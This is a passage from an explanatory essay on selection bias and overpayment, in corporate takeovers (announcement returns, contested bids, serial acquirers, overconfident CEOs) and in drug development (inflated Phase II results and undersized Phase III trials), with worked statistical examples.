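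The researchers attribute the flat average to competition between acquirers. Suppose the best-placed bidder can add $50 million to a target's value and the next best can add $30 million. The winner must pay a premium of at least $30 million and keeps at most $20 million. Years later, the best bidder for a similar target can add $80 million and the next best $60 million. The deal now creates more value, but the minimum premium has doubled, so the winner still keeps at most $20 million, even though nobody overpaid in either period.

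Other evidence supports this account. In purchases of listed companies, the combined announcement return of acquirer and target rose by about 0.1 percentage points a year. By 2017, the change in operating margins after a merger, relative to the industry, was about 2.2 percentage points better than in the 1980s. Dessaint and colleagues could not establish why mergers had become more valuable.

If they are right, average returns that stayed near zero are poor evidence that acquirers overpay or have failed to learn. Returns could also have stayed flat if acquirers had kept overestimating their targets while better deals offset the mistake.

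### Do announcement returns measure the deal?

All these trends depend on investors reacting mainly to the deal itself. Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, tested this assumption on more than 47,000 acquisition announcements from 1980 to 2018. The *Journal of Finance* published the final version in 2026, with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author.

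The researchers compared announcement returns with later outcomes, including whether the acquirer wrote down the target's goodwill within five years. Goodwill is the amount by which the purchase price exceeds the fair value of the target's identifiable assets minus its debts. A company has to write it down when the target turns out to be worth less than it paid. The researchers collected this information by hand for 6,128 deals. About 15 percent led to a substantial write-down, averaging 57 percent of the purchase price.

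The other outcomes were the acquirer's return on assets, adjusted for its industry and its earlier results, and whether the acquirer completed the deal. The table gives their correlations with the three-day announcement return. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Outcome | Correlation with announcement return |
|---|---|
| No substantial goodwill write-down | −0.004 |
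| Return on assets, years 1–3 | 0.003 |
| Return on assets, years 4–6 | −0.010 |
| Deal completed | 0.015 |

Only the link with completion is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it is too small to matter. By contrast, the correlations between write-downs and the two measures of return on assets ranged from 0.13 to 0.67. The researchers also searched many subgroups for one in which announcement returns reliably predicted outcomes, but found none.

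The outcomes were partly predictable from facts known when a deal was announced, such as its size, the form of payment and the acquirer's debt. Ben-David and colleagues used these facts to predict outcomes and ranked acquirers by the predictions. Over five years, the shares of the top 30 percent beat those of the bottom 30 percent by 8 to 11 percent. When they ranked acquirers by announcement return instead, the difference was less than 3 percent.

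In an online summary of *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David gives the example of Microsoft, which bought the security company CyberX for about $160 million and had an announcement return of 2.25 percent. Given Microsoft's size, that return implies a gain of $33.5 billion, about 200 times the purchase price. Investors were evidently reacting to something other than the deal. In about 27 percent of all deals with a positive announcement return, the implied gain was larger than the purchase price.

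Investors can learn a lot about an acquirer from the announcement of a deal. It may be buying because its own research has failed or because a competitor threatens its main business. The acquirer is usually much larger than the target, so even a small change in how investors value it can outweigh the value of the deal. Ben-David and his co-authors estimate that the dollar size of the market reaction depends 6 to 13 times as much on the size of the acquirer as on the size of the deal.

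The shrinkage formula shows how little one announcement return reveals about a deal. In Dessaint and colleagues' data, the median deal was worth 9 percent of the acquirer. Suppose acquirers pay the right price on average, but the amount by which they over- or underpay has a standard deviation of 20 percent of the price, which for a median deal is 1.8 percent of the acquirer's value. Three-day announcement returns have a standard deviation of 6.6 percent, so the deal would account for only 7 percent of their variance. If an acquirer's shares fall by 5 percent, the best estimate is that it lost 0.37 percent of its own value on the deal, or about 4 percent of the purchase price. This calculation assumes that investors judge every deal correctly, and the return reveals even less if they don't.

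### Which conclusions survive

An average over thousands of deals is more reliable than a single return because unrelated news about acquirers mostly cancels out if it is good as often as it is bad. The average is still biased if announcements tend to bring bad news about certain kinds of companies or in certain years.

The $240 billion loss is open to doubt because a dollar total gives the most weight to the largest acquirers, whose share prices are the weakest evidence about the deal. A few companies with very high share prices accounted for the loss. The improvement after 2009 is also open to doubt, because large acquirers may have had better news to report during the recovery from the financial crisis. The evidence that better governance caused the improvement has the same problem.

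Announcement returns are least reliable for comparing types of deal. By this measure, acquirers do better when they pay cash, buy private companies or are small themselves. Ben-David and colleagues divided deals into 16 groups by these characteristics and the relative size of the deal. The group with the best announcement returns had the worst later outcomes, and the one with the worst returns later did better than most.

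The fall in premiums in 2003–07 is unaffected, since researchers observe premiums directly. The five-point rise within companies is less certain, although the improvement in operating margins supports the idea that mergers became more valuable.

Defenders of announcement returns can reply that the later outcomes are also poor measures, though no detailed rebuttal of the 2026 paper seems to have been published yet. An acquirer's return on assets covers its whole business, so a deal worth 9 percent of the company has little effect on it. Managers have some discretion over when to write down goodwill. A struggling main business may also cause both write-downs and poor operating results, regardless of the deal's quality. Correlations this close to zero therefore don't prove that investors' judgments are worthless, but they leave very little evidence that announcement returns can identify the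 acquirers that overpaid.

### Winners and losers of the same contest

Longer-term share prices reflect more of what investors learn about how a merger works out, but using them to judge the merger requires a fair comparison. An acquirer may differ from the average company in ways that would have affected its shares even without the deal. In *Winning by Losing* (2012), Malmendier, Moretti and Peters compared each winning bidder with a company that tried to buy the same target and failed.

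The researchers collected takeover contests in which at least two companies made public bids for the same target between 1985 and 2012, and focused on the 56 that lasted longest. Bidders in a long contest often raise their offers several times, which suggests that any of them could have won. The winners and losers had similar finances, and their shares had moved closely together for the three years before the contest.

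The winners' and losers' shares diverged after the merger, and three years later the winners' were 24 percent behind. The gap was 35 percent when the researchers kept only contests they could confirm from newspaper reports, and 14 percent in a separate international sample. The winner did worse in two-thirds of the contests but finished at least 13 percent ahead in a quarter of them.

Announcement returns barely predicted this. They were slightly negative on average, and winners with better announcement returns did not do better later.

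Selection bias should be strong in these contests, because the company with the higher estimate is more likely to outlast its rival. But overpayment can't easily account for a gap of 24 percent. In the full sample of contests, the average premium was worth 10 percent of the acquirer's market value, so even if the winners had got nothing for their premiums, their loss would on average have been less than half the gap.

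Debt may explain some of the rest. The winners' debt, net of cash, rose from 12 to 20 percent of their market value, while the losers' stayed about the same. Winners that paid entirely in cash fell 56 percent behind the losers, compared with 20 percent for other winners, although this difference could be due to chance. The winners' operating results remained similar to the losers', which makes it less likely that the mergers had badly damaged the businesses.

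The winners' shares roughly matched the market over the three years, so the gap between winners and losers arose mainly because the losers' shares beat the market. Whether winning was a mistake depends on whether the winners would also have beaten the market if they had lost.

The losing bidders may have benefited from the winner's merger. A merger can help competitors, for example if the merged company produces less and prices in the industry rise. Malmendier and her co-authors reply that companies would not fight so hard for a merger that helped their rivals more than themselves. They are assuming that bidders can judge what a merger is worth to them, but an overconfident bidder might fight just as hard. The researchers also acknowledge that hidden differences between winners and losers could remain, and that results from contested takeovers may not apply to other deals.

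The study contains one sign that acquirers have improved. Winners fell 55 percent behind the losers in contests before 2000 but finished 14 percent ahead in later ones, a lead too small to distinguish from zero in such a small sample. Malmendier and colleagues connect the change with the decline of hostile takeovers, in which a company bids against the wishes of the target's management. Winners of hostile contests did especially badly, but the long contests included only ten hostile bids. If they are right, results improved because a risky type of deal became rarer, and the companies that still made contested bids may have valued their targets no more cautiously than before.

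### Competition that outsiders do not see

Public contests reveal only part of the competition for a company. Sellers often approach several potential buyers in private, and by the time one announces a deal, the others may have dropped out. A takeover that appears to have a single bidder can therefore be the result of an auction.

In *Do Auctions Induce a Winner's Curse?*, Boone and Mulherin (2008) identified the bidders in these private negotiations and tested whether acquirers did worse when they faced more competing bidders. They found no such effect, and so no sign of a winner's curse. Malmendier and colleagues reached a similar result for public contests, where winners did no worse against several rivals than against one. However, most of these contests had only two bidders, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

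Private competition has grown considerably. Dessaint and colleagues quote these averages per sale from a 2018 study by Liu and Mulherin:

| | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential buyers contacted | 5.9 | 7.9 | 13.4 |
| Confidentiality agreements signed | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Offers of a price range | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

In the laboratory auctions described earlier, going from three bidders to six raises the amount bidders must subtract from their estimates to correct for selection from 50 to 71 percent of the largest possible error. If takeovers worked the same way and acquirers had kept making the old correction, their returns should have fallen. Average announcement returns stayed level. Acquirers may have allowed for the additional rivals, or larger synergies may have offset a growing mistake.

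The selection effect may also be weaker in takeovers than in oil lease auctions. In Dessaint and colleagues' account, a company often wins because it can do more with the target than its rivals can, for example by selling the target's products through its own distribution network. Its high bid then reflects that advantage, much like the low bid of a construction firm with idle crews. A buyer that contributes only money has no such advantage, so if it outbids similar buyers, it has more reason to suspect that it overestimated the target's value.

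Boone and Mulherin found no relationship between the number of bidders and the winner's returns. This is slightly puzzling, because more bidders should reduce the winner's profit even if acquirers bid correctly. Attractive targets may draw more bidders and also leave more profit for the winner, which would hide the effect of competition. Studies of oil leases had a similar problem, but researchers could compare the bids with what each tract produced.

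## Repeat acquirers: whether the same company bids better next time

A company that makes several acquisitions has several chances to notice that it overpaid. If it learns, its later deals should be better, but most studies find that announcement returns fall from one deal to the next. Some researchers blame growing overconfidence. Others argue that returns would also fall if the chief executive were rational and learning.

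### Returns that fall over successive deals

In *Do Acquirers Really Learn from Their Acquisition Experience?*, Ismail and Abdallah studied 6,906 acquisitions by British companies from 1985 to 2004. Among companies that made more than one acquisition, the five-day announcement return averaged 0.83 percent on the first deal and 0.51 percent on deals after the fifth. Returns on cash deals stayed about the same.

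The fall looks much steeper in *When Good Things Turn Bad* (Yousef, 2020), which covers 23,852 deals by companies in G-7 countries from 1990 to 2012.

| Deals the company made | Number of companies | Average announcement return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,105 | 3.35% |
| 2 | 2,208 | 2.02% |
| 3 | 1,030 | 0.82% |
| 5 | 305 | 0.35% |
| 7 | 135 | −0.11% |

But this table compares companies that bought once with other companies that bought seven times, rather than following the same companies from their first deal to their seventh. Frequent buyers tend to be larger, and large acquirers have lower announcement returns, so the groups may have differed from the start. The British figures have a milder form of the same problem, because every repeat acquirer contributes a first deal but only those that kept buying contribute a sixth. When Dessaint and colleagues compared each company only with itself,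 they found that returns rose over the years but that the number of deals a company had made did not explain the rise.

Even a real decline does not necessarily mean that a company is bidding worse. It may have bought the best targets first. It has also grown, so the same gain moves its share price less. A $10 million gain is a 2 percent return for an acquirer worth $500 million, but only 1 percent once it is worth $1 billion. Investors may also have expected a series of acquisitions and raised the share price for all of them when the company announced the first. Ismail and Abdallah reject this last explanation because returns on later deals were still clearly positive.

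### Overconfident chief executives

According to the overconfidence explanation, managers whose first deal goes well credit their own skill and take less care over the next one. Ismail and Abdallah conclude that their data support this, and that companies also learn from failure. The odds of improving on the first deal's return were about seven times as high for companies whose first return was negative as for those whose first return was positive.

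Luck alone would produce almost the same result. If announcement returns were random and nobody learned anything, a company whose first return was in the bottom half would have a three-in-four chance of doing better next time, compared with one in four for a company whose first return was in the top half. The odds of improving would be 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, a ninefold difference. The British result is therefore not evidence of either learning or hubris.

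Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Who makes acquisitions?*, avoided this problem by using the stock-option measure of overconfidence mentioned earlier. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day the company granted it. Most executive options last ten years and can be used after four. Chief executives can't sell these options or legally hedge them, and much of their pay already depends on the company. Once the share price is well above the fixed price, a cautious executive should therefore use the options and sell the shares.

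Malmendier and Tate classed chief executives as overconfident if they had ever kept an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40 percent above the exercise price. An option to buy at $50 would count if the shares were worth $70 or more when its last year began. The exact threshold mattered little, because the share price was 253 percent above the exercise price for the median option held this long.

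The sample covered 394 large US companies from 1980 to 1994. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16 percent of their years in office (108 of 662), compared with 11 percent (343 of 3,249) for the others. The difference remained when the researchers compared chief executives of the same company. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, Keith Crane never held an option until it expired and made no acquisitions in his four years in the sample. His successor, Reuben Mark, held options until they expired and made four acquisitions in 11 years.

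Good inside information doesn't seem to explain why the executives in the study held their options, because they typically lost money by waiting, compared with selling and diversifying. Investors also reacted worse to their acquisitions, with three-day announcement returns averaging −0.90 percent for the overconfident group and −0.12 percent for the others. Managers who knowingly overpay to run a bigger company would have a reason to sell their shares early. A taste for risk is harder to rule out, but Malmendier and Tate point out that it doesn't fit these executives' preference for paying in cash and for buying companies in other industries.

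The criticisms of announcement returns described earlier apply to the difference in returns, but not to the difference in how often executives make acquisitions. That second difference suggests another explanation for the G-7 figures. If overconfident executives buy more often, they will be more common at companies that make many acquisitions. Average returns could then fall as the number of deals rises, even if no executive becomes more overconfident. The study doesn't test whether overconfident executives improve with practice.

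### How learning could lower returns

Aktas, de Bodt and Roll (2009), in *Learning, hubris and corporate serial acquisitions*, argue that we should expect falling returns from rational chief executives who learn. Roll had proposed the hubris hypothesis in 1986. An earlier version of the paper, *Hubris, Learning, and M&A Decisions* (2005), sets out the model step by step.

In the model, a chief executive chooses what premium to offer. A higher premium makes it more likely that the bid will succeed, but also that shareholders will dismiss the executive for overpaying. An executive who wins and keeps the job receives a bonus that depends on the target's profits and the synergies. In the simplest case, a premium of 30 percent gives a 30 percent chance of winning and, after a win, a 30 percent chance of dismissal. The best premium for the executive is then:

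premium = ½ × bonus / (bonus + loss from dismissal)

Both amounts are adjusted for risk. The executive dislikes risk, so a bonus that depends on uncertain synergies is worth less to them than a certain one of the same average size. With each deal, the executive learns to predict synergies more accurately. This makes the bonus less risky and so more attractive, and the executive offers a higher premium as a result.

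Suppose the bonus and the loss are equally large at first, and the best premium is therefore 25 percent. After several deals, the lower risk makes the bonus worth 50 percent more to the executive, and the best premium rises to 30 percent. If the target's market value is $100 million and the synergies are worth $40 million, the acquirer gains $15 million on the early deal and $10 million on the later one. For an acquirer worth $1 billion, the announcement return falls from 1.5 to 1.0 percent, even though the executive's forecasts have improved.

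Executives with hubris initially overestimate a deal's synergies or underestimate its risk, so they offer too much. If they keep their jobs, they gradually correct their beliefs in response to investors' reactions, and their premiums fall. The model therefore predicts that learning raises returns for hubristic executives and lowers them for rational ones. It also predicts that, as they learn, hubristic executives will wait longer between deals and rational ones will wait less.

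The argument shows that falling returns alone don't prove hubris, but they aren't evidence of learning either, since the other explanations also predict them. What the executives learn in this model also has little to do with selection bias, because the 2005 version assumes that the bidding reveals nothing about what the target is worth, which leaves a rational winner no selection effect to correct for. In a real contest, an executive who had just discovered selection bias would bid less, while one whose estimates had become more accurate could reasonably make a smaller correction and bid more.

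### How chief executives respond to investors' reactions

In *Corporate serial acquisitions*, Aktas, de Bodt and Roll tested the model and found that, as predicted, returns fell for executives who were probably rational and rose for those who were probably hubristic. According to Ismail and Abdallah, the test classed executives as hubristic if their first deal had a negative announcement return, after allowing for whether the target was listed. If the trend includes that first deal, luck would again produce the same pattern.

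*Serial acquirer bidding* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2011) provides better evidence because it examines bids as well as returns. It covers successive purchases of large listed US companies. On average, both rational and hubristic executives adjusted their bidding in response to investors' reactions to their earlier deals.

This is evidence that the same decision makers change their behavior in response to feedback, but not that they understand why acquirers overpay. An executive who fears dismissal might bid less after a bad reaction without changing any estimate of what targets are worth, and directors might insist on a lower bid. An executive who understood selection bias would deduct more for targets that are hard to value, even after a good reaction to the previous deal.

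Executives who respond to announcement returns may also be learning from a poor signal, because Ben-David and colleagues found almost no relationship between those returns and how deals turned out. This would fit Aktas and colleagues' model, in which executives learn more slowly when investors' reactions are less precise and, in the extreme case, "market information is just noise." But the link to executives' learning is an inference from combining the two lines of research, and neither study tested it directly.

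The shrinkage formula gives a rough idea of how slow this learning would be:

weight on past reactions = n × s² / (n × s² + v²)

Here n is the number of past deals, s is how much executives differ in their habitual overpayment, and v is the noise in one reaction. In the earlier example, where overpayment had a standard deviation of 20 percent of the price, one reaction to a median deal should get a weight of only 7 percent. If that variation is habitual, s is 1.8 percent of the acquirer's value and v is about 6.4 percent, so an executive needs 12 or 13 deals before past reactions should count as much as the executive's initial belief. If executives differ by half as much, an executive needs about 51 deals.

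Few companies make that many acquisitions. In Yousef's sample, only 140 of 10,880 acquirers made 12 or more. Like the earlier example, the calculation assumes that investors judge deals correctly. Learning could be faster when the target is large compared with the acquirer, because the deal then affects the share price more. However, Ben-David and colleagues found no type of deal whose announcement returns reliably predicted outcomes.

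### Experience in contested takeovers

A bidder that has learned about selection bias should be especially careful when others want the same target. *Acquisition experience and the winner's curse in corporate acquisitions* (Arroyabe and Hussinger, 2023) tested whether experienced acquirers pay less in these contests. It covered 4,646 purchases of listed US companies from 1980 to 2020, 303 of them with competing bidders, and controlled for size, debt, research spending and industry.

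The table shows the prices that their estimates imply for otherwise similar targets. The price that an inexperienced acquirer pays without competition equals 100.

| | No earlier acquisitions | Earlier acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| No competing bidder | 100 | 73 |
| Competing bidder | 169 | 146 |

Experienced acquirers paid 27 percent less than inexperienced ones when there were no rival bidders. When there were rivals, they paid 13 percent less, but this difference was not statistically significant. Experienced acquirers paid twice as much for a target with rival bidders as for one without. Arroyabe and Hussinger conclude that experience does not prevent overpayment when bidders compete and suggest that it may even make managers overconfident. They cite earlier research in which experienced acquirers responded less to bad news they found while inspecting a target before the purchase.

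The evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies. With only 303 contests, the estimate for experienced bidders is imprecise, and a saving of 27 percent would also be consistent with the data. The study measures the total price, controlling for the target's assets, not the premium over the target's market value. A company with excellent prospects may be worth far more than its assets and is likely to attract several bidders, so part of the extra 69 percent may reflect better targets. The study also records experience only as yes or no, so a company with one earlier acquisition counts the same as one with fifty.

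Experienced acquirers did better after winning than inexperienced ones. Like Malmendier and colleagues, Arroyabe and Hussinger followed the winners and losers of the same contests, for up to nine years after the acquisition. They compared each company's ratio of market value to book value with the average for its industry. After the acquisition, this measure was 0.06 higher for experienced winners than for inexperienced ones; the average for the whole sample was 0.73. Experienced winners also had higher sales for each dollar of assets, and probably a higher return on assets.

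A company can get better results without bidding better, because much of an acquisition's value depends on how well the two businesses combine. Suppose a target is worth $500 million on its own and an acquirer pays $600 million. If a novice adds $60 million in synergies, it loses $40 million. At the same price, an experienced acquirer that keeps more of the target's customers and staff might add $130 million and make $30 million. It has learned how to run a merger, but it may still overestimate the next target by as much as before.

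Companies probably find integration easier to learn than bidding. Managers can see within months whether the computer systems work together and whether key employees have left, and many of the same tasks come up in the next merger. They rarely find out what the target was worth to the other bidders, and most acquirers face few open contests. Still, better bidding could have contributed to the better results, because all three measures compare a result with the company's assets, and paying less for a target can mean recording less goodwill as an asset. Companies that are good at acquisitions may also be more likely to make another, so some of the apparent benefit of experience may come from selection.

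### When experience hurts

A little acquisition experience may be worse than none. In *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* (1999), Haleblian and Finkelstein studied 449 acquisitions and found a U-shaped relationship, in which performance fell as companies gained their first experience and improved as they gained more. Companies also did better when a target resembled their earlier ones.

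They attribute the early decline to companies applying lessons from past acquisitions to dissimilar ones. A manufacturer that successfully merges its sales force with a competitor's may try the same thing with a company whose customers need specialist advice. More experienced acquirers can better judge which lessons apply. This explanation is plausible, but a U-shape can also arise without learning if companies that are bad at acquisitions stop after a few and the good ones continue.

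Later research suggests that the kind of experience matters too. Ismail and Abdallah describe a 2002 study by Hayward in which announcement returns were better when a company's earlier acquisitions were neither very similar to one another nor very different, and when it had previously made small losses. Hayward also found that intervals between deals could be too short or too long. *Slower Company Acquisition Pace Can Boost Corporate Values* (UC Riverside School of Business, 2025) reports on a newer study suggesting that more time between deals may improve results because companies can integrate each purchase properly.

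These findings mostly concern lessons specific to one kind of target or merger. The correction for selection bias is more general, because an acquirer can apply the same reasoning in any industry. A company's estimates are likely to be noisier in an unfamiliar industry, so it should reduce them more there. If its acquisitions there perform worse, the company may have failed to make this larger reduction, or it may have struggled to run a business it didn't know.

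## Drug developers: how early trial results are treated when late trials are planned

Forecasts are easier to compare with results in drug development than in takeovers, because both estimate the same drug's effect on patients. A company first runs a Phase II trial, a mid-sized study used to decide whether to continue developing the drug. If the results look good, it runs a Phase III trial, a larger study to test whether the drug works.

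Statisticians have warned for decades that drugs that pass Phase II tend to look better than they are, and statisticians inside drug companies devised some of the remedies. There is much less evidence that companies plan late trials differently as a result. The best records come from cancer research, where trials published up to 2020 show no clear improvement.

### How a lucky Phase II trial leads to an undersized Phase III trial

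Suppose a drug improves patients' symptom scores by 0.30 standard deviations more than a placebo does. To estimate this effect, the company runs a Phase II trial with 178 patients, half of them on the placebo. The estimate has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.15, and the company will go ahead only if the estimate exceeds 0.30.

Half of all such trials pass, and their estimates are too high on average:

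average estimate that passes = 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.42

The 0.80 is the average distance of the upper half of a bell curve from its center, in standard deviations.

The company now has to decide how many patients to enroll in Phase III. It usually aims for a power of 80 or 90 percent. Power is the chance of a statistically significant result if the drug has the effect that the company assumes. For 90 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level, the company needs:

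patients = 42 / (assumed effect)²

This gives 238 patients for an effect of 0.42 and 467 for the true effect of 0.30. A company that trusts its Phase II estimate therefore enrolls about half the patients it needs, and its trial has a 64 percent chance of success instead of 90 percent.

The money saved by running a smaller trial is rarely worth the lower chance of success. At $50,000 per patient, adding the missing 229 patients would cost about $11 million and raise the chance of success by 26 percentage points. The larger trial is therefore worth the extra cost if success is worth more than about $44 million.

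Phase II trials are often smaller than the one in this example, which has 38 percent as many patients as the ideal Phase III trial. Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs*, cite a calculation that this proportion should be at least two-thirds but averages a quarter in practice. The Phase III trial's chance of success falls to 58 percent with a quarter and is 70 percent with two-thirds, so a correction is still needed even when the Phase II trial is large.

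A Phase III success rate far below 90 percent doesn't prove that a company has failed to correct for selection bias, because some drugs that pass Phase II don't work, and a larger trial can't change that. Suppose 90 of every 100 drugs in Phase II have no effect and the other 10 have an effect of 0.30. About two of the ineffective drugs will pass by chance, along with five of the effective ones. Phase III trials would then succeed about 65 percent of the time if companies sized them correctly and 46 percent of the time if they planned for an effect of 0.42.

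### Published warnings and remedies

Hughes and Pocock pointed out in the 1980s that deciding whether to stop or continue a trial based on its results biases the estimates. Erdmann and colleagues quote a later complaint that methods for adjusting the estimates exist but "are not applied as often as they should be".

Wang, Hung and O'Neill (2006), in *Adapting the sample size planning of a phase III trial*, tested several ways of using Phase II results to plan Phase III. They found it reasonable to plan for an effect one standard error below the Phase II estimate. In the example, the company would plan for 0.27 instead of 0.42. O'Neill was a statistician at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator that companies have to satisfy. *Better Use Of Phase II Trials Urged By FDA Statistician O'Neill*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, describes the agency's efforts to persuade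 companies to do enough exploratory work before Phase III.

The advice applies only if the company can set its threshold for going ahead below the drug's true effect. If the company in the example also subtracted one standard error before comparing the estimate with its threshold of 0.30, it would need an original estimate of 0.45 and would abandon 84 percent of drugs as good as this one.

Kirby, Burke and colleagues (2012), in *Discounting phase 2 results when planning phase 3 clinical trials*, gave another reason to lower the estimate. Phase III trials usually enroll a more varied group of patients, and the drug may work less well for some of them. Kirby and his co-authors worked at Pfizer, so people in at least one large company understood the problem. One of their suggestions was to keep 90 percent of the Phase II effect. This rule is easy to apply, but it cuts the estimate by the same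 percentage whether the trial had 50 patients or 500, whereas subtracting a standard error lowers noisier estimates by more.

Another approach is to calculate assurance, which is power averaged over the effects that the drug might plausibly have. Spiegelhalter and others proposed the idea in 1986, and O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell developed it under this name in 2005. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* explains that power is the chance of success only if the assumed effect is correct, whereas assurance accounts for uncertainty about the effect.

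Assurance does not automatically correct for selection bias. If the company accepts its estimate of 0.42 and treats the standard error of 0.15 as the only uncertainty, the assurance of its 238-patient trial is 80 percent. That is more realistic than 90 percent, but still too high, because the company has centered its range of plausible effects on an inflated estimate. If it knows that similar drugs have had true effects averaging 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and uses that information to correct its estimate, the assurance falls to 57 percent.

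van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, showed how to get this information from published trials. They collected 23,747 randomized trials from the Cochrane Database, a large collection of systematic reviews in health care. A single trial doesn't reveal a treatment's true effect, but the spread of results across thousands of trials reveals how much the true effects vary, because the amount of chance variation is known. They estimated that half of the trials had a power of 13 percent or less against the treatment's true effect. When a result only just reached statistical significance, it typically overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

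They then used these figures to shrink individual results. In the example, their published figures reduce the estimate from 0.42 to 0.30. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, and a company would do better to use past trials of similar drugs. In *Evidenced-Based Prior for Estimating the Treatment Effect of Phase III Randomized Trials*, Sherry, Msaouel and colleagues (2024) applied the Cochrane figures to Phase III cancer trials, and the results appeared overcorrected.

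The table shows what each remedy would do in the example.

| Effect that the company plans for | Patients in Phase III | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Phase II estimate (0.42) | 238 | 64% |
| 90 percent of the estimate (0.38) | 294 | 73% |
| Estimate shrunk using past trials (0.30) | 467 | 90% |
| Estimate minus one standard error (0.27) | 577 | 95% |

Erdmann and colleagues, one of whom worked at the drug company Merck KGaA, simulated whole drug development programs, including the costs of both trials and the income from a successful drug. Programs that discounted the Phase II estimate generally earned more than those that took it at face value, but the best discount depended on the costs, the likely income and the rule for going ahead.

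### How effects change between Phase II and Phase III

In *Comparison of treatment effect from randomised controlled phase II trials*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2019) compared hazard ratios for 57 cancer treatments tested in both Phase II and Phase III randomized trials, in the same type of patient. A hazard ratio of 0.75 for survival means that at any given time, patients on the new treatment die at 75 percent of the rate of patients in the comparison group. On average, the Phase II hazard ratio was 0.73 times the Phase III one for survival and 0.74 times for survival without the cancer getting worse.

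A gap of this size has a large effect on planning. Suppose a Phase II trial finds a hazard ratio of 0.67. Dividing by 0.74 gives a more realistic ratio of about 0.91. With the logarithm of the hazard ratio as the effect, the earlier formula gives the number of deaths (or cases of worsening disease) that the trial has to observe. Planning for 0.91 instead of 0.67 raises that number from about 260 to more than 4,000. Planning for 90 percent of the Phase II effect would raise the 260 only to about 320.

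Selection bias probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since a more varied group of patients could also weaken the effect. Whatever its cause, the gap means that planners who use Phase II estimates need to correct them in some way.

Only 15 of the 57 Phase III trials had positive results. A positive Phase II trial was the only characteristic that predicted success, so early results help companies choose drugs, even though they exaggerate the benefit.

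*Efficacy gap between phase II and subsequent phase III studies in oncology* (Vreman, Belitser and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict this, but it covers only drugs that won approval in Europe between 2007 and 2016. The study matched Phase II and Phase III trials of cancer drugs in 81 cases and found very small average differences. Tumors shrank in 4.2 percentage points fewer patients in Phase III, and median survival was 0.3 months shorter. Drugs whose effects vanished in Phase III would rarely have been approved, so the study leaves out most of the cases in which selection bias did the most damage.

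A study of US approvals has the same limitation. Nadler, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Magnitude of effect and sample size justification*, examined trials behind cancer drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2019. In 54 of 91 comparisons, the drug did better than the trial's planners had assumed, and in 22 it did worse. Approval favors drugs that did well in their final trial, partly by luck, so these results are weak evidence that planners are too cautious.

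The FDA's *22 Case Studies* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and medical devices that looked promising in Phase II but disappointed in Phase III. The later trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. The FDA picked these cases from many similar ones to illustrate the value of Phase III trials. It did not try to establish why the results differed, so the cases can't show how common selection bias is.

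Some cases fit the pattern of selection bias well. Roche's schizophrenia drug bitopertin reduced symptoms such as social withdrawal by 25 percent more than a placebo did in a Phase II trial with over 320 patients. Two larger Phase III trials found no significant benefit. A skin patch for nerve pain in people with HIV went into two large trials after a pilot study with 12 patients and no comparison group. Only one of the large trials found significant pain relief.

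Other late-stage failures have a different cause. Pfizer had reportedly spent more than $800 million on torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol and lowered "bad" cholesterol in Phase II and again in a Phase III trial with over 15,000 patients. The early measurements were right, but patients who took the drug in the Phase III trial were 58 percent more likely to die. Discounting the early effect on cholesterol wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was assuming that better cholesterol levels would protect patients.

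### Whether planners have lowered their expectations

If the warnings had changed how sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for trials) plan their trials, the effects they assume should have become smaller and closer to the effects they later observe.

*Assumptions of expected benefits in randomized phase III trials evaluating systemic treatments* (Gan, You and colleagues, 2012) compared assumed and observed benefits in 253 cancer trials published from 2005 to 2009. Sponsors consistently expected more benefit than the trials found. In trials that measured benefit as extra time before death or worsening disease, the median shortfall was 1.4 months. Of all the trials, 62.5 percent were negative. The year of publication made no difference, but sponsors had planned most of these trials before Wang and colleagues published their advice, so the study mainly shows how sponsors planned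 trials before it.

*Effect Sizes Hypothesized and Observed in Contemporary Phase III Trials* (Lawrence, Roncolato and colleagues, 2018) extended the record to 2015 with 213 trials of newer cancer drugs, three-quarters of them sponsored by industry. In the 115 trials that measured survival, the median assumed hazard ratio was 0.75. All but two of these trials assumed a ratio of 0.80 or lower, yet only a quarter found a statistically significant benefit. The correlation between their assumed and observed effects was only 0.14, and the assumed effects showed no association with the year of publication.

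Sponsors assumed larger effects in trials with fewer hospitals and in trials with higher planned power. This suggests that some may have worked backwards, first deciding how many patients they could afford and then assuming an effect large enough to justify that number. But other explanations are possible, since trials with fewer hospitals may have tested different kinds of drugs.

Some statisticians think that planners should use the smallest benefit that would matter to patients as the assumed effect, rather than the benefit they expect. *The importance of clinical importance when determining the target difference* defends this view against a proposal to rely only on realistic estimates. A trial planned this way has served its purpose even if it finds a smaller benefit. Van Zwet and colleagues similarly interpret the low power they found as a sign that many treatments disappoint, rather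 than that planners miscalculated. Still, a company probably wouldn't pay for a Phase III trial unless it thought the drug had a fair chance of reaching the smallest worthwhile benefit. When observed benefits regularly fall below it, companies have either expected too much or knowingly accepted poor odds.

Sherry and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by looking only at results. They analyzed 415 Phase III cancer trials published between 2004 and 2020, 87 percent of them sponsored by industry. They estimated that the median trial had 49 percent power to detect the drug's true effect, although sponsors usually aim for 80 or 90 percent. If companies had started to enroll more patients to allow for smaller effects, the results should have become stronger relative to the noise, but they appeared stable over the years.

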